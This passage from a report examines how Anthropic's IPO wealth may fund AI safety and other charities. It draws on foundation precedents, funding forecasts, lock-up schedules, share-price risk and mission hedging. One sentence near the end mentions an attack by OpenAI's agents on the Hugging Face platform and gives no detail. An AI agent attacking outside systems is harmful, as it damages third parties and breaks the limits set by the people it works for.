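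Holding so much stock also gave the foundation a financial interest in how Hewlett-Packard was run. When the company wanted to merge with its rival Compaq in 2001, the foundation, which owned nearly 10% of Hewlett-Packard, made a preliminary decision to vote against the deal. It said this would serve "the best interests of the Foundation", according to CNN/Money's *HP shareholder nixes Compaq merger* (2001).

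Foundations can also lose heavily on shares outside technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, which held mostly shares in the cereal company, lost 24% of its assets in 2000, almost the same as the Packard Foundation's 25%.

The Lilly Endowment's wealth is still tied to the drug company Eli Lilly. Its assets have more than doubled since 2022 because of the popularity of weight-loss and diabetes drugs, and it is now the largest private foundation in the United States. But it paid out only 3.4% of its assets in 2023 and 3% in 2024, and reached 5% in 2025 for the first time since 2009, according to Collins and colleagues. One likely reason is that a foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the required 5%, so its payout lags behind a rising share price. A foundation that mostly holds AI shares could likewise give more dollars every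 year and still pay out less than 5% of its assets.

The Packard Foundation is probably the closest precedent for a foundation that holds lab shares through a crash, because its fortune also came from a technology company during a boom. The lab wealth has many more owners, though, and some will sell early. Packard's trustees were also following the wishes of a dead founder, while living donors can tell a foundation to sell.

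### How did Wellcome become independent of its drug company?

When the drug maker Henry Wellcome died in 1936, his company passed to the Wellcome Trust, a new charity for medical research. The company was the Trust's only asset for the next 50 years, according to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*. In the 1980s the trustees grew worried about depending on a single asset.

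The Trust got out in three steps:

- In 1986 it sold 21% of the company on the stock market, which gave it cash to invest elsewhere for the first time.
- In 1992 it got the High Court's permission to cut its stake from 73.6% to 25%, according to The Pharma Letter's *Wellcome Sell-Off Sanctioned* (1992). It sold less than the court allowed and still held 39.5% in 1995.
- In 1995 it agreed to sell the rest to the rival drug maker Glaxo, which was offering £8.9 billion for the whole company. Wellcome's own directors opposed the bid, as Bagley and Khanna (1995), in *The Sale of Wellcome plc (A)*, describe.

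The Wellcome Trust could spend more after it sold its last stake in the drug company Wellcome to Glaxo. The stake was worth about £3.5 billion at Glaxo's price, roughly half of the £6.8 billion the Trust had afterwards, but the company paid low dividends and provided barely a fifth of the Trust's income. The Trust's director expected to have about 20% more to spend the next year and said that a "more stable asset base" would help it plan for the long term (Wilkie 1995, *A Wellcome injection of funds*). More than a third of its grants already ran for five years or longer.

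The Trust now has a global portfolio of about £38 billion. According to Wellcome's own history, the Trust has no ownership or governance tie to the company that absorbed Wellcome's business, and works with it as it does with other healthcare firms.

Like the Wellcome Trust before 1986, the OpenAI Foundation holds a huge block of one company's shares and controls that company. But it could not become independent in the same way. Although selling shares would protect its grants from a fall in OpenAI's value, the Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors. Giving up that power would mean abandoning its job of keeping OpenAI to its mission.

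Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has the opposite problem, because selling its shares would leave Anthropic's board in control of the cash.

### What became of the Facebook and FTX money?

Facebook co-founders Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg both signed the Giving Pledge but used their money very differently. Zuckerberg and his wife give mainly through their own LLC. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna worked with GiveWell on a research project that became Open Philanthropy. They let its staff look for causes where extra money could do an unusual amount of good, whether or not those causes were related to Facebook. By 2016, when few other donors were interested in risks from advanced AI, the staff had made them a priority.

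Open Philanthropy's AI safety programme grew slowly. In 2025, thirteen years after Facebook's stock market listing, the programme's annual grants were still less than 2% of the couple's fortune. Very few organisations worked on AI safety in 2016, so the staff had to help create many of the groups they wanted to fund.

Anthropic's donors will have an existing field to fund and advisers who know it. Many of the donors also understand AI better than Moskovitz and Tuna did when they began. But there are thousands of them, and most have no grantmaking staff. Their fortunes also depend much more than Moskovitz's did on whether governments restrict AI labs.

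FTX money reached the field much faster and then stopped. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's main financial backers. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with a plan to give at least $100 million that year, and AI safety was among its priorities. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never got money they had been promised. Groups that had already received grants faced the risk that the bankruptcy estate would try to reclaim them. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

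Unlike FTX's, Anthropic's shares are traded by outside investors every day, and a fall in their price without fraud would not let creditors reclaim past gifts. Still, people who hired staff and signed leases because of FTX's promises were relying on the value of one company. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

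### Will AI donors give faster?

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects more urgency this time because AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and "really transformative promise", KSL reported.

Gates set the closing date for his foundation when he was 69, and Buffett sped up his gifts because his children were getting old. Someone who thinks AI could become dangerous within a few years has good reason to give quickly even at 35, since a safety grant in 2045 may come too late to help.

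A donor who expects AI to transform the economy probably also expects her shares to rise, and may decide that she can do more good by giving later. The OpenAI Foundation has already defended keeping its shares on similar grounds. How donors weigh giving now against giving later could matter more than how generous they are.

Some early evidence suggests that staff will give quickly. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, said of people working in AI that "they are giving now, right?", although he has a business interest in saying so. Anthropic's staff gave shares in August 2026, before the listing, but the company's match gave them an unusually strong incentive. Most of their stock is still locked up, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep up that pace.

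## How much of the money could reach AI safety?

AI safety might receive about $1.8 billion a year from Anthropic's founders and staff if they give half of what they have promised, spread it over ten years, and direct a fifth of it to safety. That is slightly more than the $1.6 billion that funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give in 2026. The one-fifth share is the weakest assumption, because the founders have not said how much they want to spend on safety, and nearly all the published forecasts count gifts to every kind of charity.

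### The early guesses were too low

In 2025, when rumours of a funding round put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, a commenter on a forum for effective altruists estimated what its founders and staff might give:

- They owned about 30% of the company, or $18 billion.
- Half of that had vested, which left $9 billion.
- A fifth of them would donate a fifth of their shares, worth $360 million.
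- They would do so over four years, at $90 million a year.

The company's match would have raised this to $180 million a year at one share for each share donated, or $360 million at three for each. Another commenter thought it very optimistic to expect a fifth of employees to give so much.

About half of the staff take part in the match. By the commenter's figures, founders and staff together would give 0.6% of the company, but staff alone have pledged an estimated 1.4%. The IPO also valued Anthropic at 25 times the 2025 figure, so the same calculation would now give $2.25 billion a year before any match.

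Forum users' estimates still differed widely in 2026. One guessed that employees sympathetic to effective altruism held $20 billion of stock, and that three-quarters of them would follow through and give half, for a total of $7.5 billion over 20 years. Another expected only $250 million to $1 billion in total, most of it in the first few years. This commenter said that even people who choose high-paying jobs in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income, and guessed that senior staff, who hold most of the stock, would be more selfish than average. Others replied that the match gave staff an unusual reason to pledge, and that the founders had promised 80% of their shares.

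The August 2026 gifts and their match were worth at least $3.1 billion at the IPO price, which already exceeds the lower guess. The higher guess now looks low too, since it equals about 4% of what the founders, staff and company have promised at that price. But the sceptic was talking about money actually given, and most of the promised stock has not been transferred.

### Where does $37 billion a year come from?

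In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted forecast. She added up three pools of money and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year. Her total has since grown because the shares are worth more.

| Pool | May 2026 estimate | At November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | about $275bn |
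| Anthropic's founders | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's staff, with the match | $60bn | about $66bn |
| Total | $370bn | about $453bn |
| 10% a year | $37bn | about $45bn |

Her figure for the OpenAI Foundation was about $30 billion too high when she published it, because she used the 26% stake from before OpenAI sold new shares. Later price rises have more than offset the error. Her upper figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year.

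The 10% annual payout rate is harder to defend than the $370 billion. Ransohoff based it on her estimates of payout rates for foundations (5% to 9%) and donor-advised funds (20% to 25%). At 10%, the OpenAI Foundation would spend $22 billion a year. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, about a fifteenth of that pace.

A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* similarly objected that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the $370 billion would produce about $5.6 billion. That estimate is probably too low, because the 1.5% rate seems to apply to everything rich people own, while Ransohoff applied her rate to money already meant for charity. But she described the $37 billion as what donors would like to spend if they could find enough good things to fund, so actual spending could be much lower.

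None of these figures is for AI safety alone. Ransohoff expected donors to concentrate first on risks from AI and pandemics, but her total also covers longevity research, civic life and the arts. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has already used her range in a blog post for philanthropists to argue that "a lot of" the money should go to global poverty.

### Forecasts for AI safety alone

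*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a post from mid-2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a figure for safety alone. It estimates the part of Anthropic that will pay for good AI safety work:

| Holder | Part of Anthropic | Part of their shares that pays for good safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
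| Investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The investors' 3.5% comes from assuming that AI safety philanthropists own 5% of the investors' shares and will spend 70% of them well. The post rounds the total down from 7.5% of the company to 7%, which would be worth $105 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion.

These numbers are quick guesses, according to the post, and Anthropic's S-1 has since shown that the staff estimate was too high. The post assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their shares, or about 16% of the company, but staff pledges and the match together come to less than 5% of the company. If we correct this and keep the post's guess about how much of the pledged stock goes to safety, the staff's part falls from 3.5% of the company to about 1%, and the total falls to about 5%, or roughly $70 billion.

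Nearly half of what remains depends on early investors. The post's figures imply that safety philanthropists own more than 3% of Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is probably about 0.2%, so Jaan Tallinn, Macroscopic and others would have to own nearly all the rest of that share. They may, but the sizes of their stakes are not public.

The safety fraction also depends on which work counts as "good". A commenter on the post expected most donations from Anthropic's shareholders to fund "inoffensive safety research" similar to what the labs already do, and very little to fund efforts to pause AI development, which the commenter considered most important. Another reader replied that Anthropic's leaders seemed to favour a slightly slower pace of progress. Someone who counts only work on a pause as useful would put the safety fraction far below 17%.

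Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) tries to narrow Ransohoff's total to AI safety in the strict sense. In its main scenario, safety funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both companies' shares become easy to sell, and then stays about level until 2035. Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion of the yearly total and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion.

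Both parts of Chuzeville's $6.84 billion figure look high. The founders' part is 4.7% of their pledged wealth each year, so if they spent 10% a year, nearly half of that would have to go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's part is about twice the rate at which it now approves grants for all causes combined. But Chuzeville left out Anthropic's staff, who have a stronger reason to give than the founders and closer ties to the safety field.

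Chuzeville's starting point is also out of date. He put safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, less than half of what funders' own reports suggest, and his figure for 2027 is about a quarter of what funders expect to give in 2026. A rise to $6.84 billion would therefore be about a fourfold increase on current funding, compared with 17-fold in his model. He calls the model a scenario, not a forecast.

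### What does TechCrunch's $156 billion include?

After the listing, TechCrunch estimated that the IPO could direct about $156 billion to charity, according to UA.News. The total, based on a price of $95 a share, consists of $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion of staff pledges and $53 billion of company match. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the same shares were worth about $144 billion.

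The total excludes the founders' 80%. Adding it at $95 would bring the total to about $284 billion. The total includes the Public Benefit Fund, which may not pay for any AI safety work. Without the fund, $76 billion is left for the causes that staff choose. TechCrunch did not estimate how quickly anyone would spend the money, so its figure can't be compared with Ransohoff's $37 billion a year.

### Which causes will the donors choose?

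Nobody seems to have published a survey of what Anthropic's staff plan to fund, so the best evidence is what donors have said, which advisers they could use, and how similar funders divide their money.

The founders have mostly named causes other than AI safety, such as inequality and disease research. These stated causes may not predict their giving, because a lab's founders could have reasons to keep quiet about funding groups that might evaluate the lab. Still, a forecast that half of their money will go to safety needs evidence that they intend this, and so far there is little.

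Staff have closer ties to effective altruism, but that movement has always divided its money among several causes. Coefficient Giving, the largest effective altruist funder, expects to spend only about half of its 2026 budget on AI safety. Its outside donors have often preferred other causes, and Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from them in recent years for global health and wellbeing.

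Coefficient also seems to expect new donors to favour global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", according to KSL. New donations to global health could still help AI safety indirectly. If Anthropic's staff paid for more malaria nets, Good Ventures could move some of its money from health to safety.

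Employees who want to fund safety can choose among several advisers and pooled funds, though most only work with large donors. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to anyone giving more than $100,000. Lightcone Commons asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round. Coefficient is looking for people who will give more than $250,000 a year, and in October it appointed Joe Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists. The average staff pledge is about $7.6 million, so these minimums should exclude few of the people with the most to give.

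Not every safety fund will take the money. Transformer named the Astralis Foundation as a likely recipient of gifts from Anthropic's staff, but Manifund reports that Astralis accepts no donations from employees of major AI companies. Astralis expects to give about $100 million in 2026, so these employees cannot give through one of the larger safety funds.

Other causes are also preparing for the money, and some could spend it more easily. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months identifying what would stop it from growing quickly. Its recipients need mobile phones, so it is building a supply chain to provide many more at about $15 each, KSL reported. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influences many technology donors, called the money a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. A donor in a hurry could give GiveDirectly $100 million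 with far less investigation than they would need to find $100 million of good safety research.

Animal charities are seeking donations from the same people. Erin Woo of The Information reported that groups working on unusual causes such as shrimp welfare were preparing for gifts from AI employees. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, though he thinks midsize donors will matter a great deal.

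Economic relief competes with AI safety mainly for the company's money. Anthropic's main example for the Public Benefit Fund was help for workers, and it has also committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to The Next Web. If mass job losses began before most staff had given their shares, some staff would probably give to economic relief too.

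The OpenAI Foundation's grants are the only large example so far of how money linked to AI labs is split among causes. If its AI resilience money were divided equally among the four areas, model safety would get about 5% of the money the Foundation announced in 2026, or 14% with biosecurity and cybersecurity included. Anthropic's staff probably care more about AI safety than the Foundation's directors do, so these percentages are better treated as a low estimate than a typical one.

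### A worked estimate

A simple formula gives the yearly amount for safety:

shares pledged × share price × fraction honoured × fraction to AI safety ÷ years of spending

The founders have promised about 1.35 billion shares, staff an estimated 242 million, and the company 550 million in matching shares, for a total of about 2.14 billion. The other inputs are much less certain, so the table gives a low, a middle and a high value for each. The last column shows how far the middle result would move if only that input changed.

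| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly result if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | 2.14bn | 2.14bn | 2.14bn | |
| Share price | $41.50 | $83 | $124.50 | $0.9bn to $2.7bn |
| Fraction honoured | 20% | 50% | 90% | $0.7bn to $3.2bn |
| Fraction to AI safety | 5% | 20% | 50% | $0.4bn to $4.4bn |
| Years of spending | 20 | 10 | 5 | $0.9bn to $3.6bn |
| Money for safety each year | $44m | $1.8bn | $24bn | |
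| Compared with about $0.5bn given in 2025 | 9% | 3.6 times | 48 times | |
| Compared with $1.6bn expected in 2026 | 3% | 1.1 times | 15 times | |

The middle price is the IPO price, the low price is half of it, and the high price is one and a half times it. The low and middle estimates of the fraction of pledges honoured are based on the first signers of the Giving Pledge. If Anthropic's founders gave away the same share of their wealth as the living signers have, they would honour about a fifth of a promise to give 80%, and if they gave the same share as the signers who have died, they would honour about half. Spending the money over 20, ten or five years means paying out roughly 5%, 10% or 20% of it each year.

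The low value for the fraction that goes to safety comes from the stricter reading of the OpenAI Foundation's grants, and the high value comes from Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026. The middle value is based on guesses in the LessWrong post, which imply that about a fifth of pledged shares will pay for good safety work. This is one person's estimate and the only published figure of its kind here.

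This input matters most because moving it from 5% to 50% multiplies the result by ten, while moving any other input across its full range multiplies the result by less than five. Donors could also settle it more easily than the others, by announcing their plans. Each founder has promised shares worth about $16 billion at the IPO price. If one of them gave half of that to AI safety over ten years, the field would gain $800 million a year, half of what existing funders are expected to give in 2026.

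The low and high cases each assume that every input goes the same way. This is more likely than it would be if the inputs were independent, because some of them are linked. A donor who thinks AI could soon become dangerous is more likely to keep her promise, give to AI safety and spend quickly. A donor who loses interest would probably fall short on all three.

The middle case also treats founders and staff alike, but the evidence suggests they differ. If staff honour 80% of their pledges and give 30% to safety, while founders honour half and give 10%, the yearly total would be about $2.1 billion. That is close to the middle case, but about three-quarters of it would come from staff pledges and the match. Early employees would probably direct most of that share, so their plans could matter more to safety groups than the founders' much larger pledge.

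The formula leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, the early investors and the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation kept approving grants at its recent pace and 5% to 14% of the money went to safety, that would add roughly $70 million to $200 million a year. The formula also leaves out any growth in the shares while donors wait. It spreads the money evenly over the years, but giving will probably start slowly because of the lock-ups.

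## What could shrink or delay the money?

Anthropic's shares closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December 2026, nine days after trading as low as $80.01. The rise added about $55 billion to the value of the founders' pledge. The lock-up prevents founders and staff from selling most of their shares until at least spring 2027. The price could be much lower by then, and whatever lowers it could also reduce the money other safety funders have.

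### When can founders and staff sell or give?

The lock-up ends in steps, and the table shows the main ones. Each figure is a maximum, and holders can keep their shares after a release. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule from the preliminary prospectus, and the German site AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie: 11,49 Dollar Einstieg* (2026) gives updated dates.

| Date | Shares released (at most) |
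|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 (staff and non-founder executives) | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | 353 million each |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion, then five steps of 474 million |
| After first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3.0 billion |
| After third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion |

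Staff could sell 10% of their shares on listing day and can sell another 35% after the annual results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The shares released from 15 December to 2 February therefore probably belong mostly to earlier investors. Staff can apparently sell most of their remaining shares after the first-quarter results, which fits the spring 2027 date in the Associated Press report.

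After those two opportunities, staff must sell through a preset trading plan (a 10b5-1 plan), which sets how many shares they will sell, at what price and on what date. They can set up a plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, so someone who makes a plan in May 2027 could not sell until July. It is unclear whether gifts of shares also need a plan. The rule reduces the risk of insider trading, but it also prevents a donor who planned to give cash from selling quickly after bad news.

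The founders may transfer up to 29% of their locked shares from the spring release. For a founder with 240 million shares, that is about 70 million, or a little over a third of what she has promised to charity. The rest could stay locked until November 2027.

Before the listing, delays depended on what the company allowed. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that current and former staff with at least a year's service could sell to outside investors at that valuation in the early 2026 tender offer. Staff's donor-advised funds reportedly could sell only $250 million of shares in that round, because either Anthropic or the charities that run the accounts had capped their sales. Neither has confirmed the cap. If there was one, the shares the funds had to keep are now worth more than four times the tender price, but groups that wanted cash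 in the spring had to wait.

OpenAI's staff waited longer to donate their shares. They could donate in 2021 and 2022, but NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity* reported in May 2025 that management had prioritized a funding round and the conversion to a for-profit over donations. OpenAI reopened donations that November, about 18 months late, and gave staff only a short time to decide, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). OpenAI has said it may go public in 2027, which would give staff a public market for their shares.

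### How far could the share price fall?

AktienCheck lists what investors paid for Anthropic shares in each period, adjusted for the September 2026 split.

| Date | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.26 |
| 2023 | $1.12 |
| Early 2024 | $3.00 |
| Early 2025 | $5.61 |
| Late summer 2025 | $14.10 |
| Early 2026 | $25.91 |
| Early summer 2026 | $58.90 |
| 18 November 2026 (IPO) | $83.00 |
| 19 November 2026 | opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
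| 24 November 2026 | low of $80.01 |
| 3 December 2026 | closed at $121.04 |

Anthropic's shares fell about 10% on their second day of trading. Four days later they were below the IPO price, and then they rose by half in just over a week. Their price is so high relative to sales that slower growth alone could cause a large fall. Even at $87 a share, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At $121 the multiple is about 55. Analysts at Seaport Research said Anthropic would need "much higher growth rates over the next two years" to merit its valuation, while William Blair's analysts expected it to become very profitable (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Sinks 10% On First Full-Day Of Trading Post Nasdaq Debut*).

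The next table shows what the promised shares would be worth if the price went back to what investors paid earlier in 2026. The last column uses the middle assumptions for AI safety: donors honour half of their pledges, give a fifth of that to safety and spread it over ten years.

| Share price | Fall from $121.04 | Founders' pledge | Staff pledges and match | For AI safety each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
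| $121.04 | none | $163bn | $96bn | $2.6bn |
| $83.00 | 31% | $112bn | $66bn | $1.8bn |
| $58.90 | 51% | $80bn | $47bn | $1.3bn |
| $25.91 | 79% | $35bn | $21bn | $0.55bn |

A 79% fall would be extreme, but the Nasdaq Composite lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. After a 79% fall, the yearly money for safety would still be about as much as the whole field received in 2025.

The first investors could withstand a much larger fall in the share price. At $25.91 a share, someone who paid 26 cents in 2021 would still have about 100 times the original investment. Jaan Tallinn led the 2021 round, so his giving could survive a crash that ruined a recent employee's plans to donate.

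### What if many donors sell at once?

Anthropic's IPO put about 1.13 billion shares on the market, including the extra shares underwriters bought, which is only about 8% of the company. Founders, staff and the company have promised nearly twice as many shares to charity, so the share price would probably fall a long way if charities tried to sell them all in one month.

Donors' sales are unlikely to push down the share price. The founders' shares unlock late, and in the middle case donors would give away only about 107 million shares a year. Other holders could sell far more. The spring release alone unlocks up to 3.0 billion shares, almost four times the staff pledges and the match combined. Existing shareholders paid an average of $11.49 a share, so many would make a large profit even at $40.

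Some large buyers will arrive before then. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds, which must buy shares in the companies in an index, could buy up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of 2026. That is about 340 million shares, slightly more than the 15 December release. But these funds may do much of their buying before the biggest releases.

Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted by Financial Express, compared Anthropic with the chip maker Cerebras, which listed in May 2026 at $185 a share. He said Cerebras's price held around that level, then fell at the end of September as lock-up shares came onto the market. But Anthropic's investors already know when its lock-up shares will be released, and they pushed the price to a record less than two weeks before the December release. The price may already reflect much of the extra supply.

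If heavy selling lowered the share price by 5% from $121, the pledge from founders who cannot sell yet would lose about $8 billion in value. Donor-advised funds could make such drops a little worse, because many of them sell shares as soon as they arrive. If hundreds of employees gave in the same week, the funds would sell many of the shares at around the same time. The charities that host these funds could spread the sales over several months, but donors would then bear the risk of a price drop for longer.

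### Why do AI shares tend to fall together?

On 20 November 2026, shares in Anthropic fell about 10%, Nvidia about 6% and Meta nearly 3%. The chip makers AMD and Marvell each fell more than 8%. Investors worried that spending on AI, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for the year, was not paying off quickly enough.

These companies depend on the same spending. Labs rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy much of their equipment from Nvidia. All of them need customers to pay enough for AI to cover the cost. Investors who start to doubt this have a reason to sell shares in every company in the chain. Higher interest rates also hurt all of them by making data centres more expensive to finance.

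A similar but smaller fall came on the night of 3 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November, nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. By early morning, Anthropic's shares had fallen about 3% and Nvidia's almost 5%, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie: Erst Rekord, dann Rutsch im Nachthandel* (2026). OpenAI's shares have no daily price, so a fall in their value may not show until the company next sells stock.

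Meta's shares only partly follow the others, because the company spends heavily on AI but earns most of its money from advertising. They can also crash on their own. They lost more than three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, before the current boom.

Nvidia's shares and the labs' shares don't always move together, either. Nvidia rose nearly 30% on 23 November after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, but Anthropic did not join the rally, as *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported. Bad news for OpenAI could even help Anthropic if customers switch. Two weeks of trading is too little to measure how closely the shares move together.

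A shared fall in share prices could cost the safety field about a third of its money, by a rough calculation that leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. Suppose donors from Anthropic were giving $1.8 billion a year and other funders were giving the $1.6 billion they expect to give in 2026. If Anthropic's price halved, the field would lose about $0.9 billion of that $3.4 billion. If Meta also fell by a third, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, held only Meta shares, its part of Coefficient Giving's safety budget could shrink by another $0.27 billion. The OpenAI Foundation would probably also have less to give.

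Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example was Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and gets money from Coefficient Giving. Her claim is too strong for now, because Anthropic shares are only about a tenth of the wealth of Coefficient Giving's main funders, Moskovitz and Tuna. It would be fair for a group that grew mainly on gifts from Anthropic's staff, and such a group could face cuts like those the Packard Foundation made after the dot-com crash.

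### Could falling together be useful?

A funder may want its money to rise and fall with AI progress. If AI advances quickly, lab shares will probably rise, and safety work will also be more urgent. If AI stalls, the shares will fall, but there will be less need for the money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this strategy mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Her example was a foundation that fights lung cancer and buys extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the foundation has more patients to help and more money to spend on them.

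In her model, a foundation invests its money, and then an event changes both its returns and the size of the problem. The foundation then spends what it has left on reducing the problem. Mission hedging helps if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is larger. For example, a campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit gets more people to quit when more people smoke.

Suppose a donor has $100 million for AI safety, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Each dollar spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. She can hold AI shares or a diversified fund, both with the same average return.

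| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI shares | $180m | $40m | $110m |
| Money from the diversified fund | $110m | $110m | $110m |
| Good done per dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Good done with AI shares (millions of units) | 540 | 40 | 290 |
| Good done with the diversified fund (millions of units) | 330 | 110 | 220 |

The AI shares do almost a third more good, although they produce no more money on average. Roth Tran's formula gives the same answer:

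gain per dollar moved into AI shares = Cov(V, A − D) + average V × average (A − D)

Here V is the good done by a dollar, A is the return on AI shares, D is the return on the diversified fund, and Cov (covariance) measures how much two things move together. The AI shares return 70 percentage points more than the fund if progress is fast and 70 points less if it is slow. The covariance is therefore 0.7, and the second part is zero because the average returns are equal. Moving all $100 million into AI shares gains 70 million units, raising the total from 220 million to 290 million. The second part measures the cost of hedging, which would cancel this gain if AI shares returned 35 percentage points less than the fund on average.

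The example leaves out diminishing returns. If the first $100 million pays for the best projects, the next $80 million does less good, and the advantage shrinks. Roth Tran found little agreement on the size of the trade-offs in practice and concluded that each foundation has to work out its own case. In the version of her paper published in 2019, she says only that foundations "may" benefit. Her simplest model also assumes that owning the shares does not make the problem worse, and leaves out the possibility that owning lab shares biases a funder's judgment of the labs.

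### When would the money disappear just as safety needs it?

If a dollar spent on AI safety does three units of good when the shares fall and one unit when they rise, the AI shares in the same example fund only 150 million units of good on average, compared with 220 million for the diversified fund. Safety money could do more good when shares fall if, for example, an AI system caused a disaster. Lab shares would probably crash while governments rushed to write new rules, and those governments would need advice from groups whose funders had just lost much of their money.

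With these numbers, holding AI shares is better only if the price and the need for safety work are more likely than not to move in the same direction. With diminishing returns, that probability has to be higher still. The probability depends on what moves the price.

| Event | Price of lab shares | Need for safety money |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves fast and customers pay for it | Rises | Rises |
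| AI progress disappoints | Falls | Falls |
| An AI system causes a serious accident | Falls | Rises |
| Governments or labs pause training | Falls | Probably rises at first |
| Interest rates rise, or investors doubt AI spending | Falls | Hardly changes |
| A rival overtakes Anthropic | Anthropic's falls | Hardly changes |

Many safety groups want a pause in AI development, which could also shrink their funding. A pause would give researchers time to solve problems before more capable models arrive, but they would need money to use that time. If only Anthropic paused, shareholders who donate to safety work could lose money while other labs carried on.

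*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and that lab shares would probably crash then too. The main counterargument it gives is that lab shares are most likely to fall because AI turns out to be less capable than people expected. The post answers that the technical evidence suggests otherwise, but strong technical progress makes only that cause of a fall less likely, and prices can still drop because the work costs too much.

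The falls in Anthropic's share price during its first two weeks of trading give little support to either side. Press reports linked them to interest rates, opposition to data centres, trouble at Nvidia and doubts about AI spending. None of these made safety work clearly more or less urgent, so a donor bore these risks with no benefit to her cause.

Hedging also suits donors committed to AI safety better than those who support other causes. A commenter on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* thought AI safety was one of the strategy's most promising uses, because its supporters are often confident that the cause matters. An Anthropic employee who plans to pay for malaria nets has little reason to want more money when AI advances quickly.

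*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* compared hedging with an efficient diversified portfolio that also uses borrowed money. Under most but not all assumptions, adding more AI investment as a hedge looked worse. Anthropic's staff already own far more AI stock than a hedger would buy. The case for hedging may justify keeping some AI shares, but not keeping nearly everything in one lab, which can lose to its rivals even when AI as a whole is advancing fast.

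### Selling and buying other investments

Selling is the simplest protection once the lock-up allows it. A donor-advised fund with $10 million of Anthropic shares could sell half and buy short-term government bonds. If the share price then fell 79%, the fund would still have about $6.1 million, compared with $2.1 million if it had sold nothing. If the price doubled, it would have $15 million instead of $20 million.

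A donor who gives her shares to a donor-advised fund before the sale avoids the capital gains tax, but she cannot take them back. Whoever sells the shares gives up any later rise in their price. A charity that sold at $83 on 18 November would have missed a 46% gain by 3 December.

Buying an index fund may diversify less than she expects. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, so a fund that tracks that index would put some of her money back into Anthropic, along with Nvidia and Meta. Bonds or shares in companies that have little to do with AI would protect her better.

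Whether to sell or keep AI shares also depends on what other safety donors own. *When to diversify* notes that links between investments and a cause can be a reason either to spread money out or to concentrate it. Anthropic's staff have the most reason to sell, because their salaries and shares depend on the same company. A safety donor whose money comes from property or banking could reasonably keep some AI shares as a hedge.

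### Borrowing against the shares

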